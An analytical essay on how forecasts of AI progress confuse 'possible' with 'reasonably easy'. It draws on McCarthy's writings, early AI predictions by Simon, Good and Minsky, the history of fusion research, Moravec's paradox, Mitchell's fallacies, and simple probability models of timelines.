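# Whether "possible" is mistaken for "reasonably easy" in forecasts of AI progress

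## What McCarthy said about possibility and time

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was the American mathematician and computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop he was organising at Dartmouth College. He later invented the programming language Lisp, made some of the first proposals for timesharing (many users on one computer at once) and started Stanford's AI laboratory. He won the Turing Award in 1971. In much of his research, he tried to give computers common sense by stating everyday facts in mathematical logic.

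McCarthy is also credited with observing that when people learn that some technical goal is possible, they tend to assume that it is reasonably easy too, and so expect it soon. The exact wording has not turned up in his memos, his Stanford web pages or his interviews. But between 1973 and 2007 he repeatedly drew the distinction on which the observation depends: he was sure that machines could match human intelligence, but he refused to say when they would.

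McCarthy argued against both the possibility inference and its opposite. The possibility inference is the step from "this can be done" to "this can be done soon and without great trouble", with no separate evidence about time or effort. The opposite inference is the step from "this is hard now" or "this has failed so far" to "this is very distant or impossible".

Nobody can check a prediction that something will happen "soon" unless it comes with a date, and AI predictions give dates for different things. A capability forecast gives a date by which an AI system will pass some test or perform some task, such as beating a chess champion. A deployment forecast gives a date by which a capability will be in ordinary use, and it can be wrong even if the capability arrives on time. A timeline forecast gives a date, or a spread of probabilities over dates, for human-level AI.

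Human-level AI means a machine that can do the intellectual work people can do. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for lay readers, describes the field's ultimate aim in similar terms, as programs that solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. This leaves plenty of room to disagree about whether a given machine qualifies. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has proposed a stricter test. The machine must match a worker at the 90th percentile of skill in each of a set of jobs, after one month of training and at any cost. The funder complains that forecasts rarely define the target so precisely. Two experts who name different years may have different machines in mind.

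### Possible, but outside development range

In a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy set out his view of the field with an eye to what ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, should support. He began by arguing that it would "ultimately be possible" to make machines capable of any intellectual task humans can do, because intelligence is a mechanism and people can understand any mechanism and implement it on a computer. He added that the evidence on this point had not changed appreciably in twenty years. McCarthy did not say so, but if the case for possibility was as strong in 1953 as in 1973, it can't be used to measure progress between those years or to predict when the goal will be reached.

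Further down he called understanding intelligence "an extremely difficult scientific problem". He thought nobody understood it well enough to define a development programme with a substantial probability of producing high intelligence in a specific time. The task, he wrote, was probably about as hard as using the mechanisms of DNA to produce an artificial animal that has specified properties and breeds true, and in 1973 biologists had only just begun to splice genes.

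McCarthy put a middle category, "development range", between the merely possible and the finished. He seems to have meant goals that people understand well enough for a funded programme to have a fair chance of reaching them. In computer vision, he thought a programme to match human or primate sight could not be guaranteed to succeed. Vision good enough to be useful in industry, military equipment and consumer products such as cars was probably within development range, and some of it might even be cost-effective. Both were possible by his general principle, but he made a claim about timing only for the second.

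McCarthy revised the memo two years later under the same title, still without predicting a date. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1975) gives a second reason for confidence that AI is possible, which is that researchers had implemented a number of the mechanisms they did understand. Unlike the general principle, this reason can grow stronger from year to year, since each working program adds to it.

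### What failure so far can show

McCarthy wrote the 1973 memo, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, during a dispute over public money. James Lighthill, a Cambridge hydrodynamicist, had reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found it disappointing. In the memo, which was his notes for a debate on Lighthill's report, McCarthy replied that making machines as intelligent as humans "may take a long time", and asked why anyone should call the field a failure after 25 years. He was objecting to the opposite inference, that AI must be impossible if it is taking a long time. In 2007 he was still listing among the objections to AI the claim that it must be impossible because it had not yet reached human level.

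The weakness of his defence is that no amount of failure counts against a claim that something will happen eventually. McCarthy came close to conceding this in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, his 1974 review of Lighthill's report. He thought master-level chess probably had to wait until programmers could easily and flexibly put general patterns of pieces into their programs. He did not see how to set a date after which failure to solve that problem would make the field as a whole a disappointment.

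McCarthy also explained in the review why some colleagues had published dates and missed them. Every so often, he wrote, a researcher invents a general scheme of intelligent behaviour that is supposed to work on any problem once someone supplies the relevant knowledge. His examples were GPS, an early general problem-solving program, and PLANNER, a programming language for describing goals and ways of reaching them. In both cases, the belief that every ability would fit the scheme led to predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times. McCarthy allowed that the machines might have met the targets if the inventors had been right about their schemes.

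This is a different mistake from the possibility inference. The inventors had a separate reason for their dates, which was that they believed their method was general, but it was a bad reason. Readers need to rule out this explanation before they take an old failed prediction as proof that its author confused "possible" with "easy". McCarthy expected that one of these general schemes would most likely prove adequate in the end, and wished only that their inventors would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

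### Five to 500 years

In January 1987 McCarthy wrote answers for an interview, *AI: The Second Wave* (1987). Asked whether a machine could use common sense, he called it "possible but not easy". He said the biggest difficulty seemed to be what he called open systems, situations in which nobody has defined the concepts precisely in advance. He could "only say between 5 and 500 years" for reaching human-level intelligence.

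He had been giving that range since 1972, and it was wide because he didn't know how many ideas were missing. One brilliant idea might leave only a few years of work, or many discoveries might have to be made in sequence, as in genetics, where by his count a hundred years separated Mendel from the genetic code. As a forecast, the range commits him to very little, since counted from 1987 it runs from 1992 to 2487. McCarthy (2004) gave the same answer in a set of lecture slides: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." If the upper end had been an estimate, it should have fallen to 483 in those seventeen years. He was using the range to convey how much he didn't know.

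McCarthy was willing to give dates for things he thought people already understood. In the 1987 notes he expected industrial robots that use vision and programs for "heuristic classification" to become economically important in five to ten years. Such programs sort cases into fixed categories, such as whether to accept a credit card charge. He doubted that household servant robots would arrive within fifty years (by 2037). These are forecasts of deployment, and they follow the distinction he drew in 1973 between what was within development range and what was not.

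McCarthy thought that a personal adviser would "shortly be feasible", which fits poorly with his other guesses. The program would suggest getting several things done on one trip and reduce the chance of blunders. But knowing which errands go together, and what counts as a blunder, takes much of the common sense that he had just described as not easy. Even someone who carefully separated whether something was possible from when it would happen could underestimate how long a familiar everyday task would take to achieve.

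In his 2004 slides, McCarthy was blunter about why he gave no date. He answered "Sure" to whether people would ever reach human-level AI, since they had solved lots of difficult scientific problems. But he rejected the idea, which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil seemed to hold, that AI has a "Moore's law", a steady doubling of performance like the doubling of components on a chip. He also said that the next thousandfold gain in computer speed would not be enough, nor would bigger neural nets or more entries of the same kind in Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense facts. "Most likely we need fundamental new ideas," he wrote. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* he argued that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come, because most researchers believed that it required new fundamental ideas. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough,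 if only people had known how to program them, which would mean that a chart of computing speed can't help predict the date.

The argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the premise that ideas were the only bottleneck, and later progress has cast doubt on that premise. The language models of the 2020s are neural networks that owe much of their capability to huge increases in size and computing power, though new designs and training methods mattered too. In 2004 the trend in computing was better evidence about timing than McCarthy allowed. His undated claims did better, partly because no delay could prove them wrong. In 2007, when Go programs were very weak, he wrote that research would overcome this "scandalous weakness" sooner or later. Nine years afterwards, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

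### His own optimism

McCarthy was not always this cautious. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he told his fellow AI researcher Nils Nilsson how the Dartmouth summer of 1956 came about. He had heard about workshops run by the Defense Department and thought that a lot of smart people together could make substantial progress in one summer. This "turned out to be very much over optimistic". The proposal, as quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), rested on the conjecture that people could "in principle" describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The project therefore combined a claim about possibility with a hope about speed, but the claim did not necessarily produce the hope, which McCarthy remembered basing on the quality of the people.

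McCarthy may have had a larger hope a few years later. Open Philanthropy (2016), now Coefficient Giving, repeats a claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy began his Stanford project in 1963 aiming to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, the decade ended in the year of the cautious memo, and McCarthy learned to separate possibility from time by missing his own target. He also bet £250 that chess programs would get well beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. In the Lighthill review he said he would be disappointed to lose, "though not extremely surprised". He lost when the Scottish master David Levy, who had taken the other side of the bet, beat the strongest program of the day.

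By the time McCarthy spoke to Nilsson, he had seen several rounds of enthusiasm about AI. Both logic, his own approach, and neural nets had led people to expect success in the short term, but neither had achieved it, and he concluded that human-level AI was "quite likely to be a long term proposition". The latest example was Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level machines within a few decades. McCarthy had read its chapter on AI, which he said consisted mainly of references to various demos, and found no sufficient basis for its optimism. He did not claim to know that Kurzweil was wrong, saying "maybe it will, and maybe it won't". This is about the closest he comes in these documents to the observation that carries his name, though his complaint is about predicting dates from demos, which at least show something working.

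Another story in the interview suggests a motive for making things sound easy. At MIT, McCarthy chaired a study that recommended timesharing for the institute's next computer. He was "completely conservative" about the cost and overestimated it, which scared MIT into stalling. Looking back, he thought he should have underestimated it. An advocate can therefore have a good reason to present something possible as easy, whatever he believes, and outsiders can't tell his estimate from an honest error.

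### Simple to explain, slow to find

In an undated clip, *John McCarthy: AI will be simple*, McCarthy supposes that artificial intelligence takes 200 years and that somebody then writes a textbook explaining how to do it. He says the hardest part to write will be the explanation of why nobody thought of it 200 years before. The abilities involved lie "on the surface of our minds", he says, but people are poor observers of their own thinking.

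McCarthy's evidence comes from the history of logic. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which by McCarthy's reckoning George Boole invented 150 years later. Boole did not invent predicate calculus, which adds "all" and "some". McCarthy elsewhere credited Gottlob Frege with inventing it in 1879. A student today can learn all of this in a term. Each step looks short to someone who has already learned it, but how easy an idea is to follow is a poor guide to how hard it was to discover.

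The example shows that a simple answer can still take a very long time to find. It cannot support the figure of 200 years, and McCarthy did not offer it as a forecast. Hardly anyone worked on formal logic between Leibniz and Boole, but thousands of people with fast computers now work on AI, so they may make an equally large advance much sooner.

McCarthy told Nilsson that he had met something similar in his own mathematics. His 1951 Princeton thesis dealt with differential equations. The gradient of a solution belongs to two mathematical spaces at once, and a theorem of John von Neumann's guarantees that projecting back and forth between the two will converge on it. This gave McCarthy a method for solving such equations in principle, but at the time he could prove nothing about how fast it converged. Some thirty years later he worked out an example, and it converged "very, very slowly".

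## Why possibility alone says little about time

People who call a goal possible may mean any of four things. The weakest is that no law of nature forbids it. A stronger claim is that an example already exists, such as the human brain for intelligence. A third is that someone knows a method in outline. The strongest is that only engineering remains.

We can infer almost nothing about when something will happen from the fact that no law of physics forbids it. No law of physics rules out a railway tunnel under the Atlantic, but nobody can tell from this whether the first train will run in 2060 or 2600. McCarthy's argument from mechanism is also a claim about what is possible, so it is little help in predicting when advances in AI will come.

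An existence proof can help with timing if someone can measure the existing example. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100, a chip used to train AI. A 30-year-old has lived roughly a billion seconds, so learning everything an adult knows takes the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded the brain in computing and had far more data, so Erdil concluded that the brain's remaining advantages must lie in its algorithms. Computers in the late 1950s performed only tens of thousands of operations a second, so anyone with Erdil's estimate then would have had good reason to expect a long wait. The comparison is less useful now that hardware matches the brain, because nobody knows how long it takes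 to find a better algorithm.

If researchers know a method in outline, they can list the steps and guess how long each will take. If only engineering remains, they can also look up how long similar projects took, which guards against the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. But the claim that only engineering remains is itself partly a forecast, because it assumes that none of the steps conceals a scientific problem.

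### How far a proof of possibility can move a forecast

A short formula keeps the two questions apart:

P(done by t) = P(possible) × F(t)

P(possible) is the probability that people can reach the goal at all. F(t) is the probability that they will reach it within t years, if it is possible. Someone who makes the possibility inference learns that P(possible) is high and acts as if F(t) were high too.

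McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years can serve as an example, though he never said how likely he thought the different parts of it. One way to fill it in is a log-uniform spread, which gives every doubling of the time the same chance. Success between years 5 and 10 is then as likely as success between years 250 and 500, and for any t in the range

F(t) = ln(t/5) / ln(100)

If the goal is possible, the median time to success is 50 years, and the chance of success within 20 years, F(20), is about 30%. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the goal is possible should therefore put the chance of success within 20 years at about 15%. If a discovery then raises their probability that it is possible to 99%, the chance of success within 20 years rises to about 30%.

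So people do have a reason to forecast earlier dates when they learn that something can be done. But with P(possible) already at 0.99, further proof of possibility cannot raise the twenty-year chance above 30%. Only evidence about F can do that, and F depends heavily on the forecaster's assumptions about timing, which are separate from whether the goal is possible. If every year from 5 to 500 is equally likely, F(20) drops to 3%. If the spread stays log-uniform but ends at 50 years, F(20) rises to 60%.

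The same arithmetic applies to the opposite inference, from a lack of success to impossibility. After fifty years without success, someone who first gave the goal a 50% chance of being possible should now give it about one in three, while someone who began at 99% should still be at 98%. The expected date moves much more. Under the log-uniform spread, if the goal is possible but nobody has reached it by year 50, there is an even chance that it will take more than another century. A long run of failure is therefore weak evidence that a goal is impossible, though it is a fair reason to expect a late date. Expecting a late date also assumes that people learned nothing in those fifty years except that they had not yet succeeded.

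### Obstacles that come into view late

Much of the disagreement about F is about how many difficulties are still hidden. Suppose researchers can see four obstacles, work on them one at a time and need three years for each. Suppose also that each one they solve reveals, on average, r unseen obstacles, difficulties that nobody could notice until the earlier ones were out of the way. The first four reveal 4r more, those reveal 4r², and so on. As long as r is below 1, the expected total is

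4 + 4r + 4r² + … = 4 / (1 − r)

| r | Expected obstacles | Expected years | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 120 | 180 |

The last column shows how much projects with the same r would differ by luck alone if the number of new obstacles follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for random counts.

All four projects look identical on the first day because each has four known problems. A team that assumes its list is complete will promise a result in twelve years. After twelve years, a team with r at 0.8 will have about three new problems on average. It may feel nearly finished, but on average 48 years of work remain. If r is 1 or more, the expected total work is infinite. In this model, McCarthy's doubt about how many ideas were missing corresponds to doubt about the value of r.

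A single advance can also remove several obstacles at once. Suppose that in the project with 20 obstacles and an expected 60 years of work, one general method clears 15 obstacles in three years. The other five take three years each, so the whole project takes 18 years. A forecaster who correctly counted all 20 obstacles and allowed three years for each would have overestimated the time by 42 years.

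AI had a stretch like this after about 2010. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, a paper mostly about overconfidence, credits deep neural networks with all the major advances of the preceding decade, including speech recognition, machine translation, image recognition and protein folding. Researchers had previously treated most of these as separate problems. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extending a trend works well for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but that most of the future economic gains should come from tasks it cannot yet do. On this view, a forecaster who only extends trends will badly underestimate the pace. However, it is hard to recognise a general method in advance, and researchers once had the same hopes for GPS and PLANNER.

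The model is crude, since real teams work in parallel and real obstacles differ in size. But it shows that two people can agree about what is possible and about every known obstacle, and still disagree by a century about the date.

### Fission and fusion

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Five years later Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Within months other physicists had shown that each split releases more than one neutron on average, enough in principle to sustain a chain reaction. On 2 December 1942, four years after the discovery of splitting, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor to sustain one, though no nuclear power station fed a public grid until 1954.

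There was at least as much reason to think that fusion, which joins light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones, was possible. The Sun runs on it, and the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Physicists also had the outline of a method, which Britain was trying in a machine called Zeta at its Harwell laboratory. As Time's *Toward H-Power* explained in 1958, Zeta sent a heavy current through deuterium, a form of hydrogen, inside a ring-shaped chamber. The current stripped the atoms of their electrons, and its magnetic field squeezed the resulting plasma into a thin, hot ring. On its own, the ring wriggled and hit the chamber walls within millionths of a second. The Harwell team added a second magnetic field, which kept the plasma off the walls for up to five thousandths of a second at about five million degrees.

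Neutrons came out, as they should if nuclei were fusing. On 24 January 1958 the laboratory's head, John Cockcroft, faced 400 journalists. *Sixty years ago* (2018), a history by the international fusion project ITER, recounts that he began by cautioning that nobody had proved where the neutrons came from. Under questioning he said he was "90 percent certain" that they came from fusion. When asked about power stations, he said they would take at least ten years and perhaps as long as 50, and that "twenty plus" was the most reasonable guess.

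He was wrong about the neutrons. The American physicist Lyman Spitzer pointed out that the results contradicted theory and that "some unknown mechanism" seemed to be at work. Harwell issued a correction less than four months after the press conference. Instabilities in the plasma had produced the neutrons, and these turned out to be an obstacle that physicists could study properly only once they had machines as powerful as Zeta. Machines of Zeta's type proved a dead end, and by the late 1960s a Soviet design, the tokamak, had overtaken them.

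Cockcroft's forecast is an imperfect example of the possibility inference, because he gave a range and his colleagues knew of large obstacles. Time reported that the fuel would have to exceed 100 million degrees, about twenty times hotter than Zeta, just to return the energy put into it. Even so, there was still no fusion power station in 2008, the end of his range.

There was still no working fusion power plant in 2026. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, noted that physicists at the US National Ignition Facility had produced a reaction that briefly released more energy than it consumed. This comparison counts only the laser energy that reached the target, and the lasers drew far more from the grid. The private company Commonwealth Fusion Systems had published a power plant design that it said would produce more electricity than it used. Other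 researchers told Gibney that only results from a working reactor could validate this and that big engineering problems remained. In August, the company acknowledged on its blog, in Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that only one machine in the world had achieved net fusion energy, and said it hoped its own SPARC would be the next.

Private firms have raised almost $10 billion over a decade, by Gibney's count, and several promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) mentions that one of them, Helion Energy, plans to supply Microsoft by 2028. Sixty-eight years of delay are weak evidence that fusion power is impossible, but they are better evidence against the 2028 date.

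Physicists started closer to a working fission reactor than to a working fusion reactor. Neutrons have no electric charge, so they enter a uranium nucleus easily at room temperature. Fermi's group built a series of smaller test piles and measured how close each came to sustaining a reaction. Wartime funding paid for the pure uranium and graphite for the full-sized pile. Fusion needed conditions that nobody could produce in a controlled way, and nobody knew how plasma would behave in them. A physicist in 1958 could still have been equally sure that both were possible.

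### First steps, and easy things that are hard

After the Harwell press conference, the French newspaper Le Monde called Zeta a "first step" towards harnessing fusion. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, coined the term "first-step fallacy" for this way of thinking in AI, which treats an early success as the start of a continuous path to the final goal. He objected to the pace this implied, because getting a computer to do a little of something it could not do before is a much smaller step than getting it to do that thing well.

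Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought this too generous. In his view, a success is a first step only if there is reason to expect more steps of the same kind, and he saw no such reason in the AI programs of the 1960s. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared the claim to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

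A forecaster can make the possibility inference without a working machine, from an argument in physics or the mere existence of brains. A forecaster who commits the first-step fallacy has a working machine but overestimates how much it proves about the remaining route to the goal. The first forecaster should look for evidence about time, and the second should ask whether the method that produced the machine can be carried further.

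A forecaster can avoid both errors and still misjudge the size of the individual obstacles. People tend to assume that what they find easy will be easy for a machine. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that seeing and moving had evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at the older skills that they don't notice how hard those skills are.

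Erdil refined the argument by comparing the human genome, which holds a few hundred megabytes of information at most, with the connections of an adult brain, which hold something like 100 terabytes. The genome is too small to specify those connections directly, so evolution must have improved the brain's layout and its ways of learning instead. It would have done so most for skills that are both old and important for survival. People also differ least in these skills, and Erdil suggests that this is why we mistakenly think they are easy. Where the best people far outperform the median after the same training, machines should take over sooner. At the end of 2024 he predicted that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. In the two years since, AI has advanced much further in mathematics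 and software than in manual work.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, rejects Moravec's paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, he writes that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, he argues, but researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those out makes difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look inversely related. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning produced a breakthrough in about 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning dated largely from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared.

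Part of the test Narayanan wants exists for one small area. *CogToM* (2026) is a collection of tasks in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people see, believe and want. It compares how often two human experts agreed on an answer with how often language models got it right. The two figures were close on most types of task. On some types, the experts agreed on more than 90% of answers, while the models averaged between 30% and 80% correct. On tasks about what somebody can perceive, the experts always agreed and the models scored below 30%. *CogToM* presents these gaps as Moravec's paradox, but they are the exception in its own results. Agreement between two experts is also only a rough measure of how easy a question is.

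Narayanan's sampling argument defeats any rule that human difficulty predicts machine ease. It is weaker against Erdil, who never claimed a simple inverse relationship and offers variation between people as one signal among several. Both agree on a point that matters for estimating dates: a task feeling easy is no evidence that a machine will soon do it. Narayanan would add that AI's long failure at a task doesn't guarantee that it will still fail next year.

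### Mitchell's four fallacies after five years

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described several of these errors in a 2021 paper. Its title comes from McCarthy's remark, at the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, that "AI was harder than we thought". The paper opens with failed promises of self-driving cars by 2020, and she attributes the field's repeated swings between enthusiasm and disappointment to four fallacies. She left open whether larger networks and more data would be enough for real understanding, so she did not make the opposite inference.

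The first fallacy Mitchell lists is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, also known as the first-step fallacy. She cites three systems that people had hailed as steps towards something larger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, an anonymous reply from the same year as her paper, objected that narrow methods do spread to some extent. For example, DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which also learned chess and Atari games. The reviewer guessed that GPT-3 was already about 1% of a general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%, so GPT-3 was closer to the goal when measured in orders of magnitude. But placing these systems on a single scale assumes the continuum that Mitchell disputes.

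Mitchell's examples had different outcomes. Watson did well in demonstrations but failed in real-world settings, as Narayanan recalls. GPT-3's successors kept its basic design and now write software and work through problems in many fields. The phrase "a step toward general intelligence" was much better justified for GPT-3 than Mitchell allowed, although in 2020 it sounded just like the publicity for Watson.

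Mitchell discusses Moravec's paradox under the heading "easy things are easy and hard things are hard", and criticises DeepMind's researchers for calling Go one of "the most challenging of domains". She argues that charades is far harder for a machine because it takes acting, language and theory of mind. The reviewer accepted the point but thought researchers had already absorbed it. Since then, language models have become fluent, and they do well on most of the CogToM theory-of-mind tasks and poorly on a few. Acting out a word with a body is still a problem for robotics. Charades looked like a single distant goal in 2021 but turned out to involve several problems, and progress on them has been uneven.

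The third fallacy concerns wording. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", such as naming the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. Mitchell extends this complaint to the names of tests. By 2021 machines had beaten the human scores on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and headlines announced that computers read better than people. She argued that the tests covered only a small part of the abilities in their names, and that models could pass by exploiting statistical shortcuts. The reviewer agreed about the press but thought that specialists could usually translate a phrase like "AlphaGo's goal" into something precise. Today's models can do much more of what those names describe, but the 2021 headlines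 were still unjustified because the narrow scores did not establish a broad ability.

The last fallacy Mitchell lists, that intelligence is all in the brain, drew the sharpest criticism. She holds that human thought depends on the body, emotion and culture, so researchers are wrong to expect a pure, disembodied intelligence. The reviewer replied that even if the body contributes to thinking, this might multiply the computing needed by 2, 10 or 100, which would make little difference in the long run. A commenter on the review defended embodiment better, arguing that a body lets a learner run experiments, such as pushing a block and then not pushing it, and so learn what causes what more clearly than by watching thousands of hours of video.

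The language models of the 2020s count heavily against the strong form of Mitchell's view, since they learned a wide range of intellectual skills from text and images without having a body. Their success with text does not settle the commenter's version, which concerns how a machine learns to handle objects and use tools.

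## What early researchers predicted, and what their critics said

### A summer's work

McCarthy said the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. He had applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for funding with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested support for ten people for two months. They wanted to learn how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these in a summer.

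The Dartmouth researchers' conjecture about what machines could do "in principle" was no reason to expect the progress they predicted in two months. Their discussion of computers came closer to giving one. They wrote that the machines of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". If programming was theFmain obstacle, it made sense to bring good people together to work on it. But the IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, point out that anyone who expected AI on such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

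Armstrong and his co-authors tried to judge the proposal as a well-informed reader would have in 1955, and were impressed. The organisers had divided the problem sensibly and knew that trying every possible answer was inefficient. They had spent years turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and computers were already doing calculations that only highly trained people could do. Nobody had yet described Moravec's paradox, so it wasn't obvious that parsing an English sentence would be harder than those calculations. On this reading, the organisers were extrapolating from their own record of success, which is better evidence of how long AI would take than a bare argument that it is possible. A sceptic in 1955 could have replied that logic and information theory had dealt with the easy cases first.

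Armstrong and colleagues still call the predictions "very wrong", because every task on the list proved much harder than the organisers expected. This seems too harsh, since the organisers promised an advance on at least one task, not the completion of all of them. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon arguably made such an advance. According to *Allen Newell*, a biographical account from the National Academies Press, in December 1955 the two men conceived and programmed the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in elementary logic. In his 2006 recollection, *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy called them "the stars of the show", although they came for only a few days and had done the work elsewhere.

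McCarthy wrote in the same recollection that he had hoped for more, a breakthrough towards human-level AI. Hertog (2026), in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, describes a filmed interview in which Ray Solomonoff, one of the participants, burst out laughing as he recalled that McCarthy expected the group to "get something really going" by the end. McCarthy complained that the foundation gave only half the money, but he mainly blamed the failure on participants coming at different times and sticking to their own research. He therefore gave two different main reasons in the same year, and only one of them, that AI was hard, is about AI. A commenter on the case study suggested another reason, that the proposal was less like a forecast than like an estimate for an industrial project, which people tend to trim until it fits the budget and the deadline.

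The organisers were right that machines could use language, and machines now do, but their guess about how long it would take assumed a different method. They expected to make machines use language by describing it precisely enough to program, which nobody ever did. Language models instead learned it from examples.

### Simon's ten years

The most famous predictions of the period come from *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), an address that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. He said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs,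 or of qualitative statements about computer programs.

Simon based his ten-year forecast on what existing programs could do and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", according to passages reprinted on the blog Conversable Economist. He described a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in a way he considered creative. Another program played "a pretty fair game" of checkers, and several could play chess at a rudimentary level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and a manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors.

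Simon therefore had some evidence about time and didn't rely on possibility alone, but the evidence was thin. The Logic Theorist was not quite two years old, and he warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". He also assumed that what had worked in elementary logic would carry over to chess, music and the decisions of company boards. This is the first-step fallacy, and McCarthy later accused the inventors of general schemes of the same mistake. Simon did have a theory to justify the assumption. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) set out to explain which processes people use to solve problems and to predict how they would perform on particular tasks. If a few processes underlay all human thinking, a program that had them might need only more knowledge and speed.

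IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the address. Computers had certainly met the theorem prediction by November 2026, when Anthropic's AI, Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The music prediction is hard to score because Simon did not say which critics had to approve, and he reported that "a competent judge" already found the ILLIAC's compositions aesthetically interesting. Psychologists never wrote most of their theories as programs.

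Simon defended his predictions in an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), calling them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons, and added, "Some people never seem to learn." His verdict is reasonable if the predictions were about what computers would eventually do, but as ten-year forecasts they had failed three decades earlier.

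Simon went further in 1960, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, traced many of these predictions to their original sources. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. These included manual work in rough surroundings, face-to-face services, and some kinds of non-routine problem solving.

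The context softens the prediction less than Muehlhauser suggests. Comparative advantage is about relative productivity, so people can have it in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon himself separated the technological claim from the economic one, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". His technological claim was plainly wrong in 1980. His economic claim has proved much more accurate, and he noticed 28 years before Moravec's book that machines would be at a relative disadvantage in rough physical surroundings.

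### Dates for a thinking machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates in his forecasts more often than anyone else in these years. The table lists his forecasts, which Muehlhauser collected, alongside those of Simon and Minsky.

| Year | Forecaster | What machines would do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Good | Serve as a "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989, if it happens within a century |
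| 1960 | Simon | Be technically capable of any human work | 1980 |
| 1961 | Minsky | Perhaps surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" |
| 1962 | Good | Tackle the hardest scientific problems and design better machines | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | Far surpass anyone at every intellectual activity | By 2000, more likely than not |
| 1967 | Minsky | Leave few "compartments of intellect" to people alone | "Within a generation" |
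| 1970 | Good | The same as in 1965 | 1984 to 2004 |

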